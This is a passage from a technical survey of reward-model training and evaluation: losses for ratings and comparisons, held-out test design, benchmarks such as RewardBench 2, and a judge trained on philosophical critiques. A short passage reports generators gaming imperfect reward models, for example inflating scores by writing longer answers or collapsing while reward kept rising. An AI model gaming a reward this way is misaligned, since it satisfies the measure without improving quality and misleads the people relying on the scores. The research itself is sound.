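The margin loss gives the same penalty, 2.13, for ranking one pair correctly by too small a margin as for ranking another pair in the wrong order. It also assumes, without justification, that one step on the annotators' scale equals one unit of score. The scaled loss gives low penalties for correct rankings and the largest penalties for reversing strong preferences. Wang and colleagues add that giving strong preferences more weight should also make training less sensitive to labelling errors, because the labels for those preferences are more reliable.

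In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the models learn thresholds from the data along with the scores, rather than having them set by hand. These thresholds determine how large a score difference counts as "slightly better" or "much better". In one version the thresholds are symmetric, so swapping the two responses reverses the prediction.

### Why the scores have no zero

Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt, because the formula for updating the final layer contains only the difference between the two critiques' hidden states. Anything those states share because both critiques answer the same prompt cancels out.

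Wang and colleagues' best reward model gave the responses in a standard benchmark scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A response that scored −15 was as likely to be preferred as rejected in its pair, so the score alone did not show whether the response was good.

Comparing such scores across prompts requires an extra assumption or extra data. For example, if the candidates for every prompt were equally good on average, one could subtract each prompt's average score and compare the remainders. That assumption fails when the critiques of one argument are better on average than those of another. The extra data could be comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would link the scales. In practice, the same weights score all prompts, which is presumably why the level of the scores carried some information about quality in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments.

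Training on ratings fixes both the zero point and the unit of the scores. The scores from Wang and colleagues' helpfulness model mostly fall between 0 and 4, like the ratings, and a 3 means "mostly helpful" whatever the prompt. A developer can therefore discard every response that scores below 3, even if that leaves none for some prompts.

When labels only mark each answer as correct or incorrect, the usual loss is −log σ(*r*) for a correct answer and −log(1 − σ(*r*)) for an incorrect one. A score of 0 then means a 50 percent chance of being correct on every prompt.

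### A bell curve over ten digits

A language model can also give a rating without a new layer. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes prompting a model for one digit from 0 to 9. The score is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, rather than a digit the model writes. This gives a fine-grained score in a single pass through the model, and the same text always gets the same score.

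Training such a model on the squared error between its average digit and the expert's rating would not distinguish between sets of probabilities that have the same average. Suppose the expert rates a critique 4.5 on the digit scale. A model that splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5 has zero loss, but so does one that splits it evenly between 0 and 9, which treats a middling critique as either worthless or excellent. The second model would also be unstable on new items, because moving 10 percent of the probability from 0 to 9 raises the average by 0.9, whereas moving the same amount from 4 to 5 raises it by only 0.1.

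The researchers therefore trained the model to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If the rating is *μ* on the digit scale, the target probability of digit *k* is

*t*ₖ ∝ e^(−(*k* − *μ*)²/2*s*²)

where *s* sets the width of the curve and the ten probabilities add up to 1. The loss is the *cross-entropy* between the target and the model's probabilities *q*ₖ:

loss = −(*t*₀ log *q*₀ + *t*₁ log *q*₁ + … + *t*₉ log *q*₉)

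The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. With *μ* = 4.5 and a width of 1, the target puts 35 percent on each of 4 and 5, 13 percent on each of 3 and 6, and little on the rest. A model that matches it has a loss of 1.42. A model that puts 49 percent on each of 0 and 9 and spreads the remaining 2 percent evenly also averages 4.5, but its loss is 5.99.

Ordinary cross-entropy, with all of the target on the one correct digit, would also penalize the split between 0 and 9. But as *Let's Reason Intensively* points out, it ignores numerical distance. If the correct digit is 7 and a model puts 91 percent on one wrong digit and 1 percent on each of the others, the loss is 4.6 whether the wrong digit is 6 or 1. With the bell curve as the target, the loss is about 3.5 for 6 and still 4.6 for 1. The bell curve also suits labels as uncertain as expert ratings.

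Taking the average also matters when the model is in use. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a similar way to get ratings from 1 to 9 from a language model. In its experiments, using the most probable digit instead of the average lowered performance by 8.7 to 17.5 percent, mainly because so many responses tied.

### Learning from whole lists

When people have ranked several candidates, a listwise loss can use the whole ranking. The simplest version extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two items to many. The probability that a candidate is the best is its e^*r* divided by the sum of e^*r* over all the candidates. If three critiques score 2.2, 1.0 and 0.5, and experts prefer the one with 2.2, its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.39. To use the full order, one removes the winner and applies the formula again to the remaining candidates. With two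 candidates this is the Bradley-Terry loss, and with any number of candidates, adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

Ranking only requires scores that put items in the right order, so *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proposes an even simpler method. It trains an off-the-shelf classifier to distinguish preferred items from rejected ones and uses the classifier's output as the score.

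### Do ratings or comparisons train better models?

It is hard to test fairly whether ratings or comparisons train a better reward model, because most datasets contain only one kind of label. HelpSteer2-Preference made a fair test possible, since the same annotators had rated and compared the same responses. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs that a model orders correctly, averaged over four categories.

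| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| Ratings first, then the same ratings turned into pairs | 92.9 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well, as long as the loss used the strength of the preferences. Combining them did best. In the last row, a second stage with pairs made from the old ratings brought no improvement, which suggests that the gain came from information in the comparisons and not just from more training. Starting with comparisons and finishing with ratings gave only 92.2, possibly because the scores after the first stage were far outside the range from 0 to 4.

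These differences are small. With about 3,000 pairs and an accuracy near 93 percent, chance makes each score uncertain by about half a point. The researchers also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, which inflates all the results. The 0.3-point gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is meaningless, and the 0.7-point gain from combining the labels is suggestive at best. In practice, a team that already has expert ratings can train on them directly.

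In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on both comparisons and ratings of several attributes. The model has two linear layers on top of the same hidden state. One produces a single score and is trained on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the other predicts the attribute ratings and is trained with squared error. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so both kinds of label shape the hidden state.

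The logistic function, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability of a preference, is never steeper than 1/4. If each score is off by at most 0.4, their difference is off by at most 0.8, and the predicted probability is off by at most 0.2. Accurate scores therefore guarantee accurate comparisons. The reverse does not hold, because a model can predict every comparison perfectly even if all its scores for a prompt are 100 too high.

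The paper's main theorem is less convincing. It states that a high score from the comparison layer guarantees a decent average from the ratings layer, minus some constant. But the theorem assumes bounded hidden states, so this would be true of any two linear layers if the constant were large enough. The guarantee is informative only if the constant is small, which the theorem does not establish.

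The experiments are stronger evidence. Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, scored 64.2 on RewardBench when trained on 40,000 comparisons alone. Adding the ratings layer and the HelpSteer2 ratings raised this to 71.0. With the larger Mistral 7B, the ratings layer's score also rose, from 66.0 to 79.9, when it shared its hidden state with the comparison layer. The joint models saw both datasets and each baseline saw only one, so some of the improvement may come from having more labels of any kind. The joint Gemma model also did worse than guessing on the hard chat pairs, getting only 44.1 percent right.

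Another approach uses comparisons to train a model that outputs ratings. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, the model assigns probabilities to the ratings 1 to 9 for each response. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the preferred response gets a higher rating than the rejected one, with ties counted as failures. Suppose the preferred response has a 20 percent chance of a 5, 50 percent of a 6 and 30 percent of a 7, and the rejected one has a 60 percent chance of a 5 and 40 percent of a 6. The preferred response is rated higher if it gets a 6 and the rejected one gets a 5, with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or if it gets a 7, with probability 0.3. The total is 0.6, so the loss is 0.51.

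On the same 32-billion-weight model, this loss beat plain Bradley-Terry by 1.1 to 2.1 percent across benchmarks. But limiting ratings to a range of 1 to 9 doesn't give them a fixed meaning, because training on comparisons keeps pushing preferred responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. The researchers therefore added labels for good, normal and bad responses, and trained the model to rate these 7 to 9, 4 to 6 and 1 to 3 respectively. After this change, most scores fell in the right ranges on 200 responses that experts had picked as clearly good or clearly bad.

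These labels had mixed effects on ranking. The 32-billion-weight model improved from 66.1 to 67.3 on questions with verifiable answers but fell from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench. The researchers suspect that the quality labels, which mostly came from an AI model, were too noisy outside verifiable tasks. With more careful human labels for role-play conversations, they tested how often the highest-scoring response to a question was one that people had marked as good. This happened for 51.2 percent of questions with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, 54.1 percent with the new loss and 55.8 percent with the quality labels added. The test had only 500 questions, so chance could explain much of the difference between neighbouring figures.

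### The model underneath

The choice of language model to start from can matter more than the choice of loss. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion weights, using the HelpSteer2 ratings and comparisons and searching for a good step size for each model. At the time, more than half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard had started from Meta's Llama 3 models. Replacing Llama with the best model of similar size improved the score by 3 to 14 percent. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families did consistently better. These models are now old, but the gap is large enough to justify trying several starting points.

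A larger model does not always make a better reward model. Wang and colleagues got better results starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from Nemotron 4, which has 340 billion weights. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a model with 32 billion weights outperformed one with 72 billion from the same family.

A reward model's performance also depends heavily on what the model learned before reward training. Ahrabian and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B from different stages of development. A reward model built on the raw version, which had only learned to predict text, scored 72.9 on RewardBench. One built on a version that had also learned to imitate good answers scored 84.2. The gains were largest on safety and hard chat pairs, while scores on easy chat pairs hardly changed. Further training of the same version on preferences lowered the result to 81.6,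 and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it to 80.2. The researchers suggest that these later stages slightly damage other abilities. That decline comes from one series of models, so it may not hold in general. The gain from learning to imitate answers is several times larger than any difference between losses in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

Trying every model takes a lot of computation. Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments took about 4,500 hours of GPU time, so they checked whether published benchmark results could predict which models would make good reward models. Many benchmarks correlated strongly with the outcome, at 0.8 or more, but were poor at identifying the few best models. A formula that combined two coding benchmarks, a safety benchmark, a test of following instructions and the number of weights did better. On average, its lists of the top 5 to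 10 models overlapped with the true ones by 18 percent more than those from the best single benchmark. A team could use such a formula to shortlist models, then use its own ratings to train a reward model from each.

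## How accuracy on unseen items is tested

A team can test which of several reward models scores new items best by setting aside some human-rated items, training the models on the rest, and comparing each model's scores for the held-out items with the human ratings. The team cannot use the training items for this test, because a model can memorise them. The choice of held-out items affects what the team can learn from the test.

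### What to hold out

The simplest method is to hold out items at random. If a position in LMCA has ten critiques, a random fifth of the data will contain about two of them, and the model trains on the other eight, along with the argument they criticise and the experts' ratings. If a held-out critique repeats an objection from the training set, the model only has to recognise it in new words. This is a fair test if the team plans to rate some critiques of each argument by hand and have the model score the others, but it is too easy if the model will have to score critiques of arguments that were not in its training data.

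Holding out random pairs tests accuracy on unseen items less well than holding out the items themselves. If fifty critiques of one argument are all paired with each other, each critique appears in 49 pairs. When a random fifth of the pairs goes into the test set, each critique still appears in about 39 training pairs. A model could then do very well on the test by memorising roughly how good each critique is. It is therefore better to split the items first and form pairs afterwards.

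Holding out whole prompts solves both problems, since all critiques of a position go either into training or into the test. But a model can still judge critiques by clues to their source, which correlates with quality in LMCA. This shortcut is as easy to use on new positions as on old ones. One way to check for it is to measure accuracy only on pairs in which a language model wrote both critiques.

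Another leak comes from the language model on which the reward model is built, because it was trained on much of the web. Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 of their positions from books and took 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, so the training data may already include some of these arguments and the standard replies. When labels are based on citations, the training data may also reveal which papers became famous. Testing only on items that appeared after the training data ends prevents this, but recent papers have had little time to collect citations. Topics also change, so a lower score on later items does not prove that the earlier score depended on a leak.

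Finally, a team can hold out all items from one generator. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for a small generator, Pythia-2.8B, using another reward model's scores in place of human judgment. One model was trained only on UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses from other generators. It ordered 76.2 percent of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7 percent of pairs that Pythia had written. A model trained only on Pythia's responses reached 66.0 percent on Pythia's pairs. These pairs may be harder, perhaps because one generator's responses are more alike, but testing the first model only on UltraFeedback would still have greatly overestimated its accuracy on Pythia's responses.

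Reward models also tend to favour responses from language models in their own family. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models built on the Tulu, Llama and Qwen families ranked responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group ranked its own family's responses somewhat higher than the other groups did. A test with responses from only one language model could therefore favour reward models from the same family.

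The most realistic test for choosing among fifty critiques of a new argument uses held-out positions and critiques from the generator the team will use. Five such critiques for each of 20 positions would require 100 new ratings, which would take about 8 to 25 hours of expert time at LMCA's pace.

### Measures and what guessing would score

The most common measure is *pairwise accuracy*, the percentage of pairs in which the better item gets the higher score. Random guessing gets 50 percent.

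Picking the best of several items is harder. In *best-of-n accuracy*, as Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, define it, a model passes a prompt only if it scores the best response above every other response:

best-of-n accuracy = (1/*M*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *g*(winnerᵢ, loserᵢⱼ)

Here *M* is the number of prompts, and *g* is 1 if the model scores the winner above that loser and 0 otherwise. A single mistake makes the product 0. With four responses, random scores rank the winner first 25 percent of the time.

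Zhou and colleagues gave 19 models both pairwise and best-of-n tests, using prompts from real users. Best-of-n accuracy averaged 17.5 points lower than pairwise accuracy and separated the models more clearly. On helpfulness, GPT-4o fell from 81.5 percent on the pairwise test to 63.9 percent on the best-of-n test, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.5 to 36.5 percent. The researchers then used the reward models that output scores to choose the best of five responses on other benchmarks. Model rankings from the best-of-n test generally matched these results better than rankings from the pairwise test.

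GPT-4 produced the labels in RMB, and human annotators agreed with them on only 75 to 78 percent of a sample of pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on helpfulness pairs, agreed with the labels on 83.8 percent of those pairs. The highest scores therefore partly reflect agreement with GPT-4's judgments. Some tests avoid this problem by using questions with checkable answers, but philosophical critiques have no such answers. PPE Correctness, a test of this kind, has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

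The chance level also depends on whether a model scores each response individually or compares responses in pairs. A judge that can only compare two responses at a time must make three comparisons to pick one response over three others, and *RM-OPD* (2026) requires all three to be right. A judge that guesses each time would pass 12.5 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent for a model that gives each response a random score.

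A judge that reads two responses together can be influenced by their order. To detect this, researchers can show each pair in both orders and count it as correct only if the judge picks the better response both times. Random guessing then scores 25 percent. A judge that always picks the first response scores 0 percent, although it would score about 50 percent if it saw each pair once in random order. A reward model that scores each item separately cannot have this problem.

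The order in which two outputs are shown still affects trained judges' verdicts. In *VERA* (2026), a judge with 8 billion weights gave the same verdict in both orders for 89.9 percent of pairs. After further training on public preference data, the figure fell to 85.8 percent. A consistent verdict can still be wrong, so 85.8 percent is an upper limit on that judge's accuracy under the stricter rule.

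When the labels are ratings, researchers can also compute the correlation between scores and ratings, which is about 0 for random scores and 1 for a perfect linear match. The correlation can include every item, even a critique that is the only one of its argument, but it can hide a complete failure to rank critiques of the same argument. Suppose experts rate two critiques of one argument 0.8 and 0.9, and two critiques of another 0.1 and 0.2. A model gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Both pairs are in the wrong order, but the correlation is 0.96 because the model correctly scores the first argument's critiques much higher than the second's.

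A different weakness of squared error is that it can fall when a model moves its scores toward the middle, even if the ranking stays the same. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which all ratings are 0 or 1 and a model is right 80 percent of the time. Its average squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, but 0.16 if it answers 0.17 or 0.83. In their tests, only a few of the best models had a lower squared error than a program that gave every critique the dataset's average rating of just over 0.3.

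### Counting large mistakes more heavily

Cooper and colleagues mainly rank models by the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, which accounts for the size of each mistake. For each pair of critiques of the same position, the loss is 0 if the model orders them correctly, the difference between their human ratings if it orders them wrongly, and half that difference if it gives them the same score. The researchers average these losses over all pairs for a position and then over all positions.

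Suppose experts rate three critiques 0.95, 0.35 and 0.00, and a model gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1.

| Human ratings | Model's scores | Order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.35 | 0.6 and 0.7 | wrong | 0.60 |
| 0.95 and 0.00 | 0.6 and 0.1 | right | 0 |
| 0.35 and 0.00 | 0.7 and 0.1 | right | 0 |

The model gets one pair in three wrong, and its weighted error is 0.60/3 = 0.20. If it had reversed only the last pair, it would have got the same share wrong, but its weighted error would have been 0.35/3 = 0.12.

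A random ranking has an average error of half the mean rating difference between pairs. For these three critiques, the expected error is (0.60 + 0.95 + 0.35)/3/2 = 0.32. Because the chance level depends on how far apart the ratings are, weighted errors from different datasets are not comparable. On LMCA, random scores had an error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 tests, had an error of 0.080. GPT-5's margin of error was 0.016, so its lead over o3-pro, which had an error of 0.083, is too small to be meaningful.

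Even the weighted error does not directly measure how good the chosen item is. In the example, the model ranks two of the three pairs correctly, but it would pick the critique that experts rated 0.35, which is worse than the average of 0.43 from choosing at random. A team that only wants the best critique should therefore also report the human rating of the critique the model picks, averaged over many arguments.

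### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70 percent are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers wanted to see whether the benchmark predicts results on widely used tests of language models. Shared prompts could inflate the correlation, so they checked the prompts against twenty of these tests and found no overlap.

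| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors, in the judgment of two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request where it should |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question instead of a slightly different one |
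| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers |

In the first five domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. Prompts in the sixth, Ties, have several correct responses, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct response above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect responses should be larger than the differences among the correct ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus.

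Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, since the first version had only one incorrect response per prompt. In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted judge, scored highest at 77.2, followed by QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a trained reward model, at 76.7. Some domains have so few prompts that chance makes each average uncertain by about a point. The top five models were within 1.1 points of each other, so their order is not reliable. The hardest domain was precise instruction following, where no model in the published ranking scored above 55.3 percent.

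These rankings predate the current generation of language models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2*, an entry in a database of test results, lists 188 models and classifies the benchmark as not saturated, meaning scores can still improve. The lab classifies the first RewardBench as saturated.

Average accuracy can hide a serious weakness in one domain. In VERA, further training with no safety objective cut the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on safety from 81.4 to 50.4 percent. Yet in all five other domains, the paper's method beat two other ways of training the judge.

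Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its success at best-of-n. They generated 16 candidates for each prompt from seven other tests, covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills, and had 113 reward models each pick one candidate per prompt. The models' average results on these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. This is strong evidence that the benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones for best-of-n, but weaker evidence that it can help choose between two good ones, because the wide range of quality among the 113 models raises the correlation.

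Other benchmarks can be worse at predicting best-of-n results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences. Its ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n, compared with 0.09 for two older collections of personal preferences.

### Why the most accurate model may not be the most useful

The link between RewardBench 2 scores and results after reinforcement learning was much weaker. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same generator, Tulu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Poor reward models tended to give poor results. But suitable reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the generator to about the same level, near the 60.3 of a version trained directly on preferences.

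Some of the reward models with the highest scores did not help the generator at all in reinforcement learning. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same original model as Tulu 3 but was later trained differently. Results also fell when the reward model and the generator were trained on different prompts. Benchmark scores still predicted performance well in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the top reward model's training recipe to a model from their generator's own lineage, rather than simply download the top model.

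Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy can be a poor guide to training, partly because it ignores how far apart the scores are. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the generator's average for that prompt, and the push is larger when the difference is larger. Suppose a generator is equally likely to write any of four critiques. One reward model scores them 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, in the right order, so the best critique is only 0.015 above the average. Another gives the best critique 0.9 and the other three 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the reverse of their correct order. It gets only half of the six pairs right, but the best critique is 0.525 above the average, so the push towards it is 35 times as strong.

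The researchers measure this spread as the variance of the scores over the responses that the generator is likely to write:

Var(*r*) = average of (*r*(*x*, *y*) − average *r* for prompt *x*)²

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that as the variance of a reward model's scores across a generator's responses falls, the training time needed to raise true quality by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer, however accurate the reward model is. The variance also depends on the generator, since a reward model may separate one generator's responses well but give nearly equal scores to another's.

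Razin and colleagues made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the scores of the model that stood in for human judgment without changing their order. They put all reward models on a common scale so that their variances could be compared, and the compressed model's variance was 0.111. Training with it raised true quality much more slowly than training with models that ordered only about 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the generator's responses correctly but had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. Across the six reward models in the experiment, the gain in true quality after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberate inclusion of an accurate model with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation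 with the gain, at 0.94.

Accuracy still matters. In a second experiment, with public reward models, one model had the largest spread for every generator, and its own scores rose the most. True quality did not rise more than with the other models, because this model was inaccurate. Long training with an imperfect reward model can also lower true quality. Spread is irrelevant to best-of-n, where both reward models in the example above would pick the same critique. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

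A reward model can also be accurate for reasons that don't help a generator. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained reward models on about 360,000 Reddit comments to predict whether a comment would succeed, defined as receiving a vote score at least 40 percent as high as that of the comment it replied to. One model was given only the conversation. Another was also given the comment's community and posting time, which raised accuracy on held-out comments by 3 to 4 percent.

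The more accurate reward model, which used metadata, gave worse results when used to train Falcon 1B, a small language model. Training with the conversation-only model raised Falcon's score on a humour test from 0.498 to 0.514 and lowered its toxicity from 0.058 to 0.041. Training with the metadata model lowered humour to 0.491 and raised toxicity to 0.100. Scott and Roberts suspect *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on clues that work only in its training data. A community's size or the time of day may help predict votes, but learning about them can't help a generator write a better reply. The evidence is limited because Scott and Roberts compared the reward models on only two small generators, and with the second, Pythia 1B, the metadata model led to lower toxicity.

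Scott and Roberts trained six generators on ordinary chat prompts with the conversation-only model, which predicts votes from the text alone. Even with this model, all six did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. A reward model can predict its labels well and still do harm if the labels reward the wrong thing.

Similar gaps appear with other kinds of reward models. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out reasoning before giving a verdict. They had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. A generator trained with one kept improving, while a generator trained with the other collapsed on tests of general ability, coding and instruction following, even as its reward kept rising. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a generator trained with a reward model of 7 billion weights tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers. Answer length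 was much more stable with a reward model of 72 billion weights. RewardBench scores were a useful guide overall in that project, but a higher-scoring reward model did not always produce a better generator.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes accuracy measures that take into account how much each mistake would harm training. Ordinary accuracy treats all wrongly ordered pairs alike, but some of these mistakes do no harm in reinforcement learning and some even help. The new measures usually predicted the quality of the trained generator better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. A team that wants to train a generator may therefore have to try a few reward models in short training runs and have people rate the results.

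## How well scores carry over to new kinds of items

A reward model that does well on held-out critiques can still fail on the fifty critiques a team wants to rank, because those may differ from the training data in ways the held-out ones do not. They may address an argument on a topic that none of the rated critiques touched, draw on ideas more recent than the training data, come from a different generator, or express familiar objections in different words. The team may also want something the original raters cared little about, such as brevity. Researchers call all of these *distribution shift*, but a model can cope with one and fail at another, so each needs separate evidence.

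### Later papers, other fields and peer review

Tong and colleagues tested their citation-prediction models under three kinds of shift. Each model writes out its reasoning before naming which of two papers it predicts has more citations, and training rewarded only correct answers. The table shows how often the version built on Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, picked the right paper in both presentation orders.

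| Test | What is new | Pairs | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers up to 2024 | nothing | 728 | 66.3 | 80.6 |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | date | 514 | 71.6 | 78.2 |
| Citations of biology preprints | topic | 160 | 45.0 | 71.2 |
| Reviewers' scores for conference submissions | standard of quality | 611 | 76.8 | 87.7 |

The trained model was nearly as accurate on papers from 2025 as on older ones, but training improved accuracy by less. The gain shrank from about 10 points to 6 in computer science and from 19 to 9 in physics. Some of what the model learned may therefore apply only to the years in its training data. The two tests also differ in other ways. The researchers paired 2025 papers from the top quarter of a subcategory with papers from the bottom quarter that appeared within five days of them. Because the papers had less than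 a year to collect citations, these labels mostly reflect early attention.

To isolate the effect of topic, the researchers trained a second set of models on computer science papers alone. These are the results for Qwen3-30B:

| Field | Before training (%) | Trained on computer science (%) | Trained on all fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.8 | 79.1 | 83.5 |
| Mathematics | 70.5 | 63.9 | 78.7 |
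| Physics | 59.4 | 65.8 | 78.7 |
| Other fields | 65.5 | 73.1 | 82.3 |

Training on computer science helped the model with physics and the other fields, including economics and statistics, but its accuracy in mathematics fell by 6.6 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 122 mathematics pairs, which would mean the model got eight fewer right, a drop that could be due to chance. All seven other models in the study improved at mathematics after the same training.

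The difference between the last two columns is more dependable. Adding the other fields to the training data raised accuracy by 13 points in physics and 15 in mathematics. Part of the gain comes from having four times as many training pairs, since accuracy in computer science also rose by 4 points, but most of it probably comes from training on papers in the field being tested.

The peer-review result is less impressive than it looks, because the pairs had very wide gaps in score and the untrained model already got 76.8 percent of them right. Reviewers and citing authors also tend to like the same papers. Some of the submissions may have been among the 1.4 million training papers, in which case the model had already learned from their citations. The model did handle a new question, since the test asked which paper was more likely to be accepted.

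Small models appear to improve far more than large ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 7.0 to 72.1 percent on the ordinary citation test and from 1.6 to 73.7 percent on peer review. Much of this gain comes from the scoring rule, which requires a model to pick the right paper in both orders. A model that scores 1.6 percent, far below random guessing, is nearly always choosing by position or failing to give a usable answer. A model with no judgment could reach 50 percent by learning to pick the same paper in both orders. Perhaps only about the last 20 points of these gains reflect anything the model learned about papers.

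*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a much larger loss when topic and date changed together. The models take a benchmark's goal and descriptions of two research ideas as input, and predict which idea scored higher on the benchmark. The 11,488 pairs came from public leaderboards for language tasks. No idea was in both the training and test sets, but pairs from the same leaderboard could be in both. With the same rule about order, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 20.1 to 77.1 percent. GPT-5 got 61.1 percent without training on the task.

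The researchers then collected 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, using papers from 2024 or later. The trained model got 45.7 percent right and GPT-5 got 46.0 percent, so the trained model lost its 16-point lead. GPT-5 had not trained on either set, yet its score also fell by 15 points, which suggests that the new pairs were harder. They included near-ties that the first test had left out. About half of the trained model's 31-point drop may be due to this added difficulty, and the rest to skills that did not carry over.

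Results were better on a second new test of 1,750 pairs, which another team had built from a variety of fields using its own method. The same model got 63.4 percent and the best variant 67.5 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for an earlier system based on GPT-4.1 that could also look up papers. Using either test alone would have been misleading about how well the training carries over.

### A judge trained on about 340 critiques

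The most direct evidence for philosophical critiques comes from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*. The researchers trained their single-pass judge, a version of Qwen 3.6-27B, on five different splits of the LMCA critiques and tested it on the held-out critiques. They measured weighted pairwise ranking error, which is about 0.17 for random scores.

Training lowered the error on all five splits. It closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models reasoned at length and rated each critique three times. The smaller model wrote no reasoning, but this raised its error only slightly. In a preliminary test, the untrained Qwen model had an error of 0.108 without reasoning and 0.100 with it, while Opus 4.8 had 0.065 without and 0.050 with.

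Training in the main experiments probably stopped too early, after three passes through the training critiques. The researchers later tried twelve passes on one of the splits. They also tested the judge on Mandarin translations of the held-out critiques.

| Training on this split | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| 3 passes, 343 critiques | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
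| 12 passes, 262 critiques | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The longer run trained on fewer critiques because the researchers set some aside for validation. After twelve passes, the judge reproduced the training ratings almost exactly, yet its error on held-out critiques had fallen by another 30 percent. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, saw overfitting on the second pass through their comparisons. The longer run's result is encouraging for teams with few ratings, but it comes from a single data split.

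Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques, especially those written by language models. One test split had 58 model-written critiques with an expert rating of 0.1 or less. The untrained model gave these an average score of 0.72 and scored 29 percent of them at 0.9 or more. It gave 42 equally weak critiques by people an average of 0.62 and scored 10 percent of them at 0.9 or more. After training, no critique in either group scored 0.9 or more.

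The untrained model may have overrated model-written critiques in particular because it mistook fluent, confident writing for quality. Another possible cause is that prompted judges helped select LMCA's critiques, though the researchers consider this effect fairly weak, and nobody chose critiques to fool this particular model.

The first explanation raises the possibility that the trained judge improved just by learning to mark down text that sounds like a language model. To test this, the researchers had the held-out critiques reworded. The trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained model and gave each reworded critique nearly the same score as the original. On the Mandarin translations, the judge did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits, though the twelve-pass result suggests that longer training might fix this.

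These tests rule out a judge that relies on particular phrases, but not one that relies on cues that survive paraphrasing, such as the choice of objection and, usually, the order of the points. Suppose language models often object that some term is undefined, and that this objection is usually weak in LMCA. A judge could learn to give all such critiques a low score without checking whether the term matters to the argument. It would also score the rewrites and translations correctly, but it would reject a good critique that made the same kind of objection.

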